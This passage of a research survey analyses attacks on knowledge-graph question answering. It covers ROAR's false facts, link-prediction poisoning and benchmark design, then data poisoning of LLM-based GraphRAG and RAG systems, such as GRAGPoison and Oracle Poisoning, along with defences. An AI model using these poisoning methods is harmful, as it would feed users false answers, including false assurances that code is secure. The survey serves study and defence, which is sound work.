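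They attribute this to distance. The false facts sit around the anchor, while the search for misleading evidence starts from the forced answer, and the influence of both fades along the path between anchor and answer. The combined attack held up better. With the three-hop anchor, the forced answer still had a Hits@5 of at least 0.44 and an MRR of at least 0.30. In degradation attacks on mitigation questions, however, the combined attack did slightly worse with the longer patterns than misleading evidence alone, probably because poorly chosen false facts made the choice of evidence worse.

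This fading must come from the learned networks that compute each hop, from the imperfect match between the chosen facts and the intended positions, or from both, because neither exact matching nor simple geometry requires it. In a graph read edge by edge, one false edge is enough to complete a wrong route, whether the chain has two hops or four. In the one-dimensional example, where each hop adds a fixed number, moving the anchor by two units moves the final position by two units however many hops follow. The fading also reflects the decision to work near the anchor, so a long pattern may not protect against an attacker who adds a false edge close to the answer.

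This result and the previous one could have the same cause. If a branch's influence on the final position weakens with its length, then long branches elsewhere help the attacker and a long target pattern hinders them. Vulnerability would then depend on the length of the attacked branch relative to the others. A three-hop target pattern among other three-hop branches should be about as vulnerable as a one-hop pattern among one-hop branches, apart from any loss along the pattern itself. The published results don't isolate that comparison. Changing the anchor from a browser to an attack technique also changes how many facts surround it and how many answers it leads to, so length isn't the only difference between the three patterns.

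### Why treatments and mitigations responded differently

The attack should do worse on mitigation questions than on vulnerability questions because their target pattern is longer. In the 2021 tests it did, with false facts giving an MRR of 0.29 for mitigations and 0.53 for vulnerabilities. In 2023 the two types were nearly equal, with a Hits@5 of 0.59 and 0.55. In the medical graph, the forced-answer attack was much stronger on treatment questions, which have an extra hop, than on diagnosis questions (0.86 against 0.37), but the degradation attack was weaker. False facts lowered Hits@5 by 0.22 for the right diagnosis and by only 0.10 for the right treatment.

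Xi and colleagues attribute this to how the last hop is connected. On average, a mitigation in the threat graph has edges to 0.64 vulnerabilities, and a treatment in the medical graph has edges to 16.2 diseases. Most mitigations belong to exactly one vulnerability.

They don't explain the mechanism, but it may follow from the counting argument. If each mitigation belongs to one vulnerability, an attack that shifts the system to a different vulnerability also shifts it to a different mitigation, so the attack should be about equally effective on both types of question. If a treatment is used for 16 diseases, many wrong diagnoses lead to the same treatment. An attacker can force throat lozenges as the answer by moving the question near just one of the diseases that lozenges treat, but removing the right treatment requires moving the question away from all the diseases that share it. In the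 small worked graph, a shared remedy protected credential-reset in the same way.

This explanation accounts for both medical results, but it relies on a single forced treatment, throat lozenges. They may be linked to far more or fewer than 16 diseases, and their Hits@5 before the attack was higher than the forced diagnosis's (0.10 against 0.02).

### More false facts can do less

Xi and colleagues varied the budget and found that the combined attack came close to its best results with 50 to 100 false facts and one or two misleading conditions. Results declined at 200 facts, which is plausible because ROAR selects the best-fitting facts first. The second hundred therefore always fit the anchor's intended position worse than the first, and may move the anchor away from it.

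This does not happen with exact matching, where adding more edges can't weaken an attack on a question without negation, though it may make the attack easier to detect. In embedding systems, a defender can't assume that a larger attack is stronger, and an attacker who chose facts for their joint effect might need fewer than ROAR does.

### How much the attacker has to know

In the medical and general graphs, ROAR stayed nearly as effective as long as the attacker's copy of the graph contained at least half of the target's facts. In the threat graph, the attacker needed about 70%. On Freebase, the forced answer's Hits@5 fell by less than 0.15 when the overlap shrank from 100% to 50%. The attack lost much of its strength below roughly 30% overlap in the medical and general graphs, or 50% in the threat graph. With false facts alone on Freebase, Hits@5 fell by more than 0.39.

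Xi and colleagues suggest that facts chosen using a very incomplete copy fit poorly into the real graph. Losing whole questions may also weaken the attack, because ROAR plans it using questions sampled from the surrogate graph. A question that needs three particular edges has a 34% chance of surviving random deletion at 70% overlap, 13% at 50% and 3% at 30%. The threat graph may be more sensitive because it has only about six facts per entity, compared with 66 in the medical graph and 41 in Freebase, so each deletion removes more of the information that determines an embedding. The default overlaps of 70% and 50% are at the lower end of the range in which the attack worked well, so a real attacker with a slightly less complete copy could do noticeably worse than the main results.

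The attacker's model of the system mattered more than the authors' description suggests. In a separate test, they planned the attack on Query2Box with GQE as the surrogate, and the attack on GQE with Query2Box. The table compares the rise in the forced answer's Hits@5 with that in the main test, where the surrogate had the right type of embedding:

| Question type | False facts, right type | False facts, wrong type | Combined, right type | Combined, wrong type |
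|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Mitigation | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Diagnosis | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers across models, especially when it uses misleading evidence, because different embedding methods behave in similar ways. That conclusion is fair for the combined attack, which kept more than half of its effect in every case, but false facts alone lost more than half of their effect for every type except treatments. When Xi and colleagues changed only the size and depth of the surrogate in 2021, false facts lost little of their effect. The forced vulnerability's MRR was 0.48 and 0.50 with the two altered surrogates, compared with 0.53 originally. For an attacker who can only add facts, knowing whether the system uses boxes or vectors is therefore much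 more useful than knowing its exact architecture.

The attack works even when the intermediate entity is missing from the graph. In another 2023 test, Xi and colleagues imitated newly discovered threats by deleting a quarter of the vulnerabilities and diseases, then asking for their mitigations and treatments. False facts still raised the forced answer's Hits@5 by 0.50 for mitigations and 0.61 for treatments, only somewhat less than in the main test. Exact matching can't follow a route through a missing entity, but embedding systems can because they compute a position for it. This makes them useful for new threats but also leaves them open to the attack.

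### What the experiment can't settle

None of these tests compares multi-hop question answering with single-link prediction under the same attack. The baseline attacks come from research on link prediction, but Xi and colleagues ran them on the same multi-branch questions as ROAR. The baselines' poor results show that these attacks don't transfer well to such questions, but not whether single links are harder or easier to corrupt.

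For one-hop branches, the forced answer's MRR rises from 0.23 to 0.37 to 0.51 as the number of branches falls from seven to five to three. If this trend continued down to one branch, which is plain link prediction, the MRR would reach about 0.65. A single link would then be more fragile than an intersection of several direct links, but less fragile than a three-branch question whose longest branch has two hops. This estimate is tentative because one branch is outside the tested range, and the score could level off or jump when no other branch competes with the attacked one.

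The drug test comes closest to a single-link experiment, because its answer is the relation between two given entities. With 400 false facts, Xi and colleagues made the forced relation rank first for an additional 10% of drug-disease questions and 3% of drug-gene questions. This does not prove that single links are robust, because the false facts reached the drugs only through their category, and the graph, system and measure all differ from those in the threat tests.

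The results also don't measure the effect of a single false edge. A budget of 100 facts can give one anchor many false neighbours, and dividing the total effect by 100 would be meaningless because adding another hundred can reverse part of the effect of the first. The results also don't show where in the graph a false edge does most damage, because ROAR only adds edges that start at the pattern's anchors or their neighbours. The 2023 results use only one hand-picked answer for each type of question. Diagnoses and treatments that start from the same anchor in the same graph differ by 0.49 in Hits@5, so a different choice of answers could plausibly have produced quite different averages.

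## Link-prediction attacks and benchmarks: are chained links more fragile than single ones?

The ROAR experiments didn't attack single links and longer questions under the same conditions, so they can't show which are easier to corrupt. A comparison first needs a definition, because "more fragile" can mean at least three things:

- **Exposure:** more edges can change the answer. To show this, researchers would change edges one at a time and count how many of the changes alter the top answer.
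- **Damage:** one changed edge produces more wrong answers. This takes a fixed set of questions and a count of the wrong answers that enter the top five after each change.
- **Cost:** an attacker needs fewer edges to get one wrong answer. Here researchers would raise the budget from one edge upwards and record when the attack first succeeds.

These measures can disagree even under exact matching. The next table shows two of them for the small worked graph, counting only false edges that fit the entity types.

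| Question | Right answers | False edges that change the answer | Deletions that change the answer | False edges needed for a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which malware targets BusyBox? (1p) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox? (2p) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Which malware targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks? (2i) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |

The chain is exposed at seven edges and the single link at four, but attacking either takes the same number of edits. The intersection has the same exposure as the single link and can take more edits to attack. Damage is the same for all three because, in a graph this small, no single false edge adds more than one wrong answer to any of these questions. In a larger graph, a false first hop can lead to an entity with dozens of answers.

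In a system that learns embeddings, any edge might affect any answer, so these numbers can't be determined from the graph alone and have to come from experiments.

### Attacks on single links

Attackers of link prediction usually pick a target fact and try to raise or lower its score. A direct attack changes edges of the two entities in that fact. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) also described an indirect attack, which changes edges further away and affects the target through training.

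Other attacks exploit the way relations combine. If a graph records where people were born and which country each town is in, a link predictor can learn that people usually have the nationality of their country of birth. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021) used such patterns to make a wrong answer, or decoy, outrank the right one. For example, an attacker could add the false fact that a French woman was born in Milan, so that the predictor ranks "Italian" above "French" as her nationality. MaSS, an attack from 2023, adds paths that make a chosen false link look true.

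These attackers target specific facts, whereas Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, try to lower accuracy overall. They first extract two-step rules from the graph. Their deletion attack removes facts that reliable rules imply, which also removes examples from which a system could learn those rules. Their addition attack swaps one relation in unreliable rules to make them worse, then adds the facts that the altered rules imply. For example, it might add a false birthplace that supports the rule that people are born in the country where they studied.

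Zhao and colleagues used this method to add 10% more edges to WN18RR, an extract from WordNet. The MRR of DistMult, a simple link predictor, fell from 0.39 to 0.24, whereas it was 0.40 after adding the same number of random false edges. On FB15k-237, the attack lowered DistMult's MRR only from 0.25 to 0.24. Attacks based on three-step rules were weaker than those based on two-step rules.

So link prediction already depends on multi-hop structure. The evidence for a predicted link may span several edges, which gives an attacker more edges to target than the one-hop query suggests.

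### One edge per target

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAtKGE*, come closest to measuring cost for single links. They use a language model to choose one edge to delete or add for each target fact. They attack only facts that four link predictors all ranked first, so MRR starts at 1. After the attack, DistMult had these MRRs:

| Graph | Chosen deletion | Random deletion | Chosen addition | Random addition |
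|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, after one well-chosen deletion per target, the right answer stayed first for only 14% of targets. An example from Li and colleagues suggests why. The target links "feverish" to "pyrexia" as derivationally related, and the attack deletes the same link in the opposite direction. That reverse link is almost a copy of the target, and adding an edge leaves it in place, which may be why additions did so little.

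FB15k-237 has about 19 training edges per entity, compared with two in WN18RR, and Li and colleagues think this richer evidence protects it. The chosen edges did hardly more damage than random ones to DistMult, but somewhat more to another predictor, TransE (an MRR of 0.64 after deletion, against 0.76). Even random changes cut DistMult's MRR by a third. Retraining probably causes part of that drop, because facts selected for being ranked first tend to rank lower when the system trains again.

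This attack also uses multi-hop structure. For additions, Li and colleagues choose decoy entities from two or three hops around the target and prefer central ones, such as entities that lie on many shortest paths.

These figures do not show that single links are more fragile than the questions ROAR attacked. By default, ROAR uses the same 100 false facts against every question with a given pattern, while Li and colleagues use one edge per target fact. The graphs, systems and starting ranks also differ.

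### How many links a benchmark question leaves to guess

Running the same attack on the 1p and 2p questions of a standard benchmark would not settle whether chained links are more fragile than single ones, because most 2p questions require predicting only one link, and the graph already contains the other.

For each answer, Gregucci and colleagues look for the route with the fewest missing links and, among those, the one with the fewest hops. They call the case partial inference if the graph contains some of the links on that route, and full inference if it contains none.

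One example is an ip question that asks which actor performed in a film that was shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray. Kirsten Dunst and Andy Serkis are both correct answers. Only one of the three links that lead to Dunst through a Spider-Man film is missing, while all three that lead to Serkis through *King Kong* are missing. The benchmark treats both answers as equally hard.

Answers like Dunst's make up almost the entire benchmark. The table shows their share in FB15k-237 and the MRR that Gregucci and colleagues measured for QTO. (They gave QTO the same link predictor as CQD, which may be why its scores are lower than in the tests by Bai and colleagues.)

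| Shape | Answers with one missing link | MRR on those answers | MRR when all links are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1p | 100% | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 2p | 98.1% | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| 3p | 97.2% | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| 2i | 96.0% | 0.408 | 0.057 |
| 3i | 91.6% | 0.564 | 0.054 |
| ip | 96.7% | 0.253 | 0.081 |
| pi | 86.8% | 0.359 | 0.073 |

The low scores in the last column barely affect the published averages because so few answers belong there. For 3p questions, only one answer in a thousand does, so the 3p score in that column is also imprecise. *One Model, Any Conjunctive Query* (2024) likewise notes that many simple questions in the existing benchmarks have easy answers.

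### The benchmark as a deletion experiment

The scores for one missing link can also be used to compare query shapes indirectly. To build the benchmark, researchers held back about 12% of the edges at random, as a deletion attack with no chosen target would. With the full graph, QTO would rank all these answers first. With one link missing from the best route, its MRR is 0.47 for a single link, 0.17 for a two-hop chain and 0.56 for an intersection of three branches. The pattern is similar on NELL995, a graph of facts that software extracted from web pages, where the scores are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.60 respectively.

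By this measure, losing a necessary link hurts a chain much more than a single link, while a three-branch intersection does about as well as a single link or better. This is likely because the known branches of an intersection rule out most candidates, whereas the known links in a chain can add candidates. For example, if the graph already lists 100 pieces of malware that target BusyBox, a remedy behind a missing link competes with the remedies for all 100. In line with this, Gregucci and colleagues found that CQD's MRR falls as the number of known intermediate entities grows.

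This evidence covers random deletions, not deliberately chosen ones, and doesn't cover false edges. It also includes only answers that lost every complete route. A chain often has several routes to the same answer, so it may lose all of them less often than a single-link query loses its one link. The scores therefore measure how bad the result is once deletions have removed every route, but not how many deletions do so.

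### The balanced benchmarks

Gregucci and colleagues built harder versions of both benchmarks, FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H. (Abbasi and Heindorf evaluated CQD-SHAP on both.) For each query shape, they sampled 10,000 answers for every simpler shape it can reduce to, and 10,000 more with all links missing. On FB15k-237+H, QTO's MRR falls from 0.166 to 0.049 for 2p queries and from 0.546 to 0.101 for 3i queries.

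The number of missing links explains only part of this fall. For 3i questions, QTO scores 0.400 with one missing link, 0.065 with two and 0.082 with three. The simple average of these scores is 0.18, but the published total is 0.10. The total probably gives less weight to the easy answers because MRR averages over questions, and the easy answers may be concentrated in fewer of them. The new questions also seem harder in other ways, since the score for one missing link was 0.564 on the old benchmark. Comparisons of attacks should therefore use the scores for each number of missing links, not the totals.

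A third benchmark, ICEWS18+H, uses dated political events. Systems train on the earliest 80% of the facts and must predict later ones. QTO's MRR there is only 0.166 for single links and 0.026 for 2p questions, so a random split may make even link prediction look easier than it is in practice.

The separate groups also show what happens when a system trusts existing edges. CQD-Hybrid scores every known edge 1 and every other link at most 0.9. These are the MRRs for 2i questions on FB15k-237+H:

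| Missing links | CQD | CQD-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.184 | 0.220 |
| Both | 0.108 | 0.054 |

Trusting known edges improves the score when the right answer has one, but halves it when the right answer has none. Presumably, wrong candidates with one known branch then get a full score for that branch and rank above the right answer. An injected edge would give a false answer the same advantage. The table therefore supports the earlier inference about hybrids, although every edge in this test was true.

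### Comparing neural systems with a path count

Brunink, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Still Counts*, tested whether neural systems do better on these harder questions than a method with no training. Their method, RELAX, counts paths. One of their examples asks where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located, when the graph lacks both the link to his team and the link from the team to the USA. RELAX goes through these steps:

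1. It replaces Judge with "any player" and counts the paths from players through their teams to each location. The USA and Canada get five paths each, Mexico three, and France and Spain one each.
2. It breaks ties by counting only the last relation. The USA has 100 located-in edges and Canada 80, so the USA comes first.
3. It breaks any remaining ties by the number of edges of any kind that lead to each location.

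The first step removes the anchor, so the ranking is the same for every player. RELAX still competes well on long chains. For 3p questions on FB15k-237+H, its MRR of 0.039 equals or beats that of four of the five neural systems, including CQD and QTO, and the best system reaches 0.040. For 2p questions it scores 0.040, against 0.044 to 0.052 for the neural systems. It does much worse than they do on single links (0.315 against at least 0.406) and on ip questions (0.053 against at least 0.079). RELAX also counted paths through validation edges, which may have given it a small advantage.

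Brunink and colleagues also found that the top answers from RELAX and the neural systems overlap little, and that combining the two approaches improves results. The neural systems therefore seem to find different answers and not just count paths, so the similar scores don't show which edges they depend on. False edges at the anchor would have little effect on long chains if the neural systems depended as little on the anchor there as RELAX does.

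Under RELAX's count, Mexico is two paths behind the leaders. One false edge placing a team with three players in Mexico would add three paths and put Mexico first for every player. In a single-link question with the same counts, each false edge would add only one to Mexico's count, so the attacker would need three. With RELAX, an attacker therefore needs fewer false edges for a chain than for a single link, because RELAX counts a last-hop edge once for every anchor that reaches it. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack.

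### What an attack score on the older benchmarks measures

Suppose an attack lowers a system's MRR on the 2p questions of FB15k-237. In 98% of cases, the system had to predict only one link, because the other was already in the graph. The attack may have spoiled that prediction, making it a link-prediction attack on a longer question, or it may have affected the existing link by deleting it or adding false edges next to it. The MRR mixes these two effects and gives almost no information about how the attack affects two predictions in a row. ROAR's questions raise the same issue, because the system had to infer only part of each answer.

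The choice of questions can also distort the measured damage. The USA is an anchor in 30% of the older benchmark's 3i questions, so an attack on its edges could affect all of those questions. Gregucci and colleagues cap each anchor and relation at 20% of the questions of any one shape. Arakelyan and colleagues note that the older benchmarks also leave out questions with more than 100 answers. Those may include the questions where one false edge does the most damage.

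### A fair comparison

FB15k-237 would suit a direct test, because Li, Zhao and Gregucci and their colleagues all used it. The test could go as follows:

1. Pick held-back edges and ask about each one in several ways. If "BusyBox, target-by, Mirai" is missing, the 1p question asks which malware targets BusyBox. The 2p question asks for the remedies, the 3p question for other malware that those remedies stop, and the 2i question adds that the malware launches DDoS attacks. Other questions should put the missing edge at a later hop.
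2. Keep only questions with exactly one missing link, and match them for the number of right answers and known intermediate entities. Add a second set in which 2p, 3p and 2i questions all have two missing links. (A 1p question can't have two.)
3. Use one link predictor for all shapes, once with CQD and once with QTO. The difference between them would help to separate damage to predictions from damage to known links, because only QTO reads existing edges.
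4. Run a single-link attack and an attack planned on whole questions against every shape, with the same budgets, for example one, two, five and ten edges. Otherwise, a difference between shapes could just mean that one attack was better designed. ROAR's adapted baselines cover only link-prediction attacks on longer questions.
5. Retrain several times with no changes and with random changes, and subtract the average drop in each case.

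The correct answers should also have similar ranks before the attack. If 2p answers with two missing links have an MRR of 0.04, no attack can lower it by more than 0.04, and the questions would look robust only because the system was already failing. Li and colleagues avoid this by attacking only facts initially ranked first. The same rule would work here, but it would leave few chains with two missing links, and those may be unusually easy.

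To measure how large an attack must be, researchers would record the smallest edit budget that puts a chosen wrong answer first in half the questions. To measure damage, they would count new wrong answers in the top five across all questions, including those the attacker didn't target. CQD would allow a further check because it scores each link separately. If the right answer to a 2p question drops in rank but the missing link, queried alone, keeps its rank, the damage comes from the rest of the chain. If both usually drop together, the chain's weakness comes mainly from predicting that single link.

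Exposure would take the most computation to measure. Testing every deletion would mean retraining the system 272,115 times, once for each training edge, and there are far more possible additions. Testing a random sample of a few hundred edges at each distance from the anchor would be more practical. It would give an estimate of how many edges matter for each query shape and show whether they lie near the anchor, near the answer or somewhere else.

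## Attacks on question answering over graphs: where changed edges do most damage

The ROAR tests didn't compare false edges next to the anchor with false edges elsewhere in a question, but attacks on systems that take questions in ordinary language provide some evidence on this. Some of these systems translate the question into a formal query and run it exactly on the graph. Others fetch edges that look relevant and pass them to a language model as text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

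An attacker could change an edge next to the anchor, an edge next to the answer, a bridge edge (one that determines which intermediate entity the question passes through), or an edge at a hub (an entity with many edges). These positions overlap. In a one-hop question, the same edge touches both the anchor and the answer. In a two-hop chain, the first edge touches the anchor and also determines the intermediate entity. Any entity in a question can be a hub. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would have to move the changed edge while keeping its plausibility, the number of changes and the false answer the same.

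### Deleting edges next to the answer

Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *LoSA*, attacked MST5, a system that translates questions into database queries. They ran it on Wikidata and on DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. For each of 208 questions, the attack goes through these steps:

1. It runs the query and notes the answer.
2. It collects the edges that touch the answer and have a relation that the query uses.
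3. It deletes the first k of these edges.
4. It runs the query again.

The attack succeeds if the system returns a different answer. An empty result doesn't count.

| Most edges deleted (k) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Wikidata | 9.8% | 5.6% | 11.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% |

If empty results count as successes, the rates rise to about 70% on DBpedia and 60% on Wikidata. Pokharel and colleagues think the success rate falls above seven deletions because more results are then empty and so don't count. The attack had little effect on other questions, whose F1 score (a combined measure of correct and complete answers) was about 0.98 afterward.

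The higher rates mostly confirm that an exact query fails without the edges it follows. In the small worked graph, the attack on the analyst's question would delete all three mitigate-by edges that lead to credential-reset, leaving the answer empty. Deleting the first-hop edges instead would have the same effect.

The stricter rates are harder to interpret. Without negation or ranking, a deletion can't add an answer to an exact query, so a changed result that isn't empty must contain only some of the original answers. For example, "What mitigates malware that targets the camera?" originally returns credential-reset and patch. Deleting the edges around credential-reset leaves only patch, which is still correct, but a rule that requires only a changed answer could count this as a success.

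Deleting a single fact can make a ranking question return a wrong answer. If someone deletes the length of the longest river, for example, the second-longest takes its place. Pokharel and colleagues found that the attack succeeded mostly on questions with superlatives, several conditions or indirect relations. They don't give counts for each type, so it isn't clear how much more fragile these questions are than simple ones.

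They conclude that an attacker can break a chain of reasoning at any single point, but they deleted edges only at the answer and didn't compare this with random deletion. Some questions may have survived because their answers are hubs. An answer such as a large country can have hundreds of edges with a relation the query uses, and the first seven may not include the one the query depends on.

### Adding false answers at the last hop

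The attack in *RAG Safety* also adds edges at the answer end of the question. The attacker can see the graph but doesn't know the right answer. They use GPT-4 to generate five wrong but plausible answers, and a second language model to predict which chains of relations could answer the question. For each wrong answer, the attacker adds up to four edges, or up to 20 per question, to a set of about 4,200 edges around the anchor. They prefer edges that complete a chain whose earlier hops are all true. If the graph has too few of these chains, they add a whole false path through a random intermediate entity.

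The tests use two sets of questions about Freebase. In WebQSP, 65% of questions take one hop and the rest take two. In CWQ, 41% take one hop, 39% take two and about 21% take three or more. For comparison, a baseline adds 20 edges that link the anchor to random entities. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| System | WebQSP: no attack | Random edges | Chosen edges | CWQ: no attack | Random edges | Chosen edges |
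|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | – | – | – |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

(RoG stands for "reasoning on graphs" and is not the ROG system of Zhang and colleagues. G-retriever was too slow to test on CWQ.)

RoG lost almost half its score on WebQSP, mainly because it returned more wrong answers alongside the right ones. Its precision fell from 74% to 34%, while its recall fell only from 76% to 64%. This resembles exact matching, where false edges add answers without removing any. For example, when asked which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office, RoG first answered Spanish, which it reached through Chile. After the attacker added false language edges to Chile, RoG answered Italian, German,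 French and Spanish.

The random edges at the anchor did far less damage than the chosen edges, but much of the difference comes from the content of the edges rather than their position. The result therefore doesn't show that the anchor is a poor place for an attack. The chosen edges had a relation that suited the question and a plausible answer at the other end, while the random ones often had neither. If the chosen edges had harmed only the two-hop questions in WebQSP, RoG's F1 on those would have had to fall by about 94 points to produce the overall drop, which is hardly possible. They almost certainly harmed one-hop questions too, where both attacks use the same position.

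*RAG Safety* doesn't report results by number of hops. Scores fell less on CWQ, which has the longer questions, but the attacker's chosen wrong answer ranked first at least as often there as on the other dataset. The rates were 43% on both for RoG, 19% on CWQ versus 14% on the other for GCR, and 29% versus 19% for SubgraphRAG. CWQ also has more questions with a single right answer, which leaves fewer right answers for a false one to outrank, so the comparison can't show whether an extra hop helps the attacker.

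The differences between systems probably have more to do with how they fetch edges than with the language model that writes the answer. *RAG Safety* suggests that GCR was more robust because it leaves the final choice to a general-purpose model, in this test GPT-3.5. But when GPT-3.5 wrote RoG's answers, RoG lost 36% of its F1 on WebQSP, compared with 10% for GCR. The attack also had an advantage against RoG because it predicted relation chains with the same model RoG uses to plan its search.

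### A false relation that several questions share

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked an earlier hop in GraphRAG, a type of RAG system in which a language model first builds the graph from documents. Their attack, GRAGPoison, adds text to those documents and relies on the system to turn it into edges.

In one example of an attack on GraphRAG, a user asks how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet and how to detect it. Both questions depend on the relation "Stuxnet uses DLL Injection", a technique for running code inside another program. The attacker writes that Stuxnet now uses a different technique, Process Hollowing. If GraphRAG accepts this, it follows the wrong technique for both questions and answers both incorrectly, even if every later edge is true.

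The attacker doesn't see the graph. A language model splits each target question into steps and guesses which relations the question needs. The attacker then repeatedly picks the relation that covers the most remaining questions, until every question is covered. This applies the counting argument from the small worked graph to the target questions only. Each false relation covered 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average.

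Liang and colleagues compared GRAGPoison with PoisonedRAG, which adds text that directly states a wrong answer, such as a false way to mitigate Stuxnet. In a graph, this amounts to adding a direct edge from the anchor to the wrong answer. On four sets of about 300 questions each, PoisonedRAG made GraphRAG answer 58% to 68% of questions wrongly, while GRAGPoison made it answer 76% to 96% wrongly.

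The position of the false relation doesn't explain this gap by itself. GraphRAG favours edges between well-connected entities, so the attacker also adds supporting entities, five by default, and links them to both Process Hollowing and Stuxnet. Liang and colleagues report that going from no supporting relations to three raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. Even if these are relative gains, the false relation alone would have succeeded on at most about 58% to 70% of questions, roughly the same as PoisonedRAG.

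*KEPo* (2026), a related attack on GraphRAG, also became more successful as the attacker linked more of the injected texts together. Neither result shows that the number of edges was the cause, because each supporting text in GRAGPoison also repeats the false claim. Extra copies of the text did little to improve the attack, but Liang and colleagues tested this only with the supporting relations already in place.

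The attack also succeeded on 87.8% of 130 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, compared with 89.2% in the main test on the same dataset. Longer questions therefore gave almost no protection, although the paper doesn't report success rates by which hop the attacker changed.

### Defences against GRAGPoison

Rewording the question lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, which makes sense because the false relation stays in the graph however the user phrases the question. Letting the language model use its own knowledge lowered the rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points.

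Liang and colleagues also had GraphRAG answer each question three times and checked whether its reasoning was the same each time. This check stopped about 10% of attacks on the geographic and medical questions but didn't work on the cybersecurity ones. A system can repeat the same wrong reasoning if it starts from the same false edge every time.

Another defence tried to detect injected text by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. It did hardly better than chance on text written by GPT-4o. On text from the smaller Llama 3.1-8B, when it caught 80% of the injected passages, it also flagged 60% of the genuine ones.

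Trust scores worked much better. When each passage carried a note rating its trustworthiness, the attack's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the experimenters gave questionable sources 3 out of 5 and clean sources 5 out of 5. The test shows that GraphRAG can use reliable trust scores, but a defender would still have to work out which sources deserve a low one. A false claim inserted into a trusted source would still carry that source's high score.

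### Whether hubs are the best targets

An edge from a well-connected entity can affect many questions, so an attacker might look for the entities with the most edges. *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, from Toronto Metropolitan University, tests this approach on three citation networks. The system under attack ranks papers by how close their embeddings are to a query, and the attacker removes a few of a paper's links to push it down the ranking.

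Removing links chosen by the degree of the neighbouring paper (its number of links) demoted 36% to 70% of the target papers, depending on the network and the model. PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important nodes, did about as well, at 36% to 73%. The study's own method, a neural network trained on earlier removals and the rank changes they caused, succeeded on 53% to 85%. Degree and PageRank therefore help to some extent but miss many of the most harmful edges. The published success rates don't include random removal, so it is unclear how far either measure beats chance.

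The study also offers a proof that degree can't reliably predict damage, but the proof only rules out a formula based on the degrees of an edge's two ends that is exactly proportional to the change in rank for every edge. Degree could still have a rough but useful correlation with damage. The study extends the argument to PageRank because it treats PageRank as capturing only direct connections, but PageRank depends on the whole network.

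These results come from removing edges that touch the target node, in networks with a single type of link. They compare edges at the same position, so they don't show whether attacking a hub further away would do more damage. In a knowledge graph, total degree is probably an even poorer guide, because a question follows only certain relations. A product with a thousand edges doesn't act as a hub for "What mitigates malware that targets X?" if only two of those edges link it to malware that targets it.

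*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes an attack on GraphRAG that breaks up hubs without removing a stored edge. The attack alters pronouns and other references in the documents so that the system no longer links several passages to the same entity. One well-connected entity becomes many separate ones, and long chains that ran through it break. The damage comes from many small edits together, so it can't be attributed to one edge.

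*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disrupts both highly connected entities and the links that connect a question's steps. The combined attack's success doesn't show which part did more damage. Comparing them requires running each part alone with the same number of changes.

### When a changed edge has little effect

The position of a changed edge matters only if the system uses the graph. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained two question-answering models with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge such as "child, at location, classroom". They then froze the models and, in separate tests, swapped relations between edges throughout the graph, replaced each relation with the least plausible one, connected every edge to unrelated entities, or deleted all but ten edges. Accuracy changed little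 or not at all.

The likely reason is that these models also receive the question and the possible answers as text. If a model does almost as well with ten edges as with the whole graph, most of its answers come from elsewhere, and an attacker would gain little by choosing where to change edges. Raman and colleagues' fifth method searched for implausible relations that kept performance high. Its results show that a nonsensical graph can be harmless to these models, but they don't rule out damage from a few edges chosen to do harm.

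In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that had to look up their facts in a graph of software code. The graph had 42 million nodes, but each goal needed only one or two changes. In one scenario, they added a chain of three functions that falsely showed user input passing through a safety check before reaching a database. The model concluded that the code appeared to be protected against malicious database commands.

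All nine models accepted the altered facts in all 269 valid trials when the question pointed them towards those facts, but in only 3% to 55% of trials when the question was open-ended. The wording of a question can therefore matter as much as the position of the changed edge, because it affects whether the model relies on the false fact.

### The four positions compared

| Position | Evidence from added edges | Evidence from removed or altered edges |
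|---|---|---|
| Next to the anchor | 20 random edges lowered F1 by 0.2 to 5 points (*RAG Safety*) | None that separates this position |
| Bridge | A false shared relation with supporting relations led to 76% to 96% wrong answers (Liang and colleagues) | Splitting entities broke long chains (*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*) |
| Next to the answer | Up to 20 chosen edges lowered F1 by 5 to 32 points (*RAG Safety*) | Deletions changed or emptied about 60% to 70% of answers (Pokharel and colleagues) |
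| Hub | Supporting relations around a false entity raised success by 40% to 60% (Liang and colleagues) | Degree found harmful edges less often than a trained model did (*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*) |

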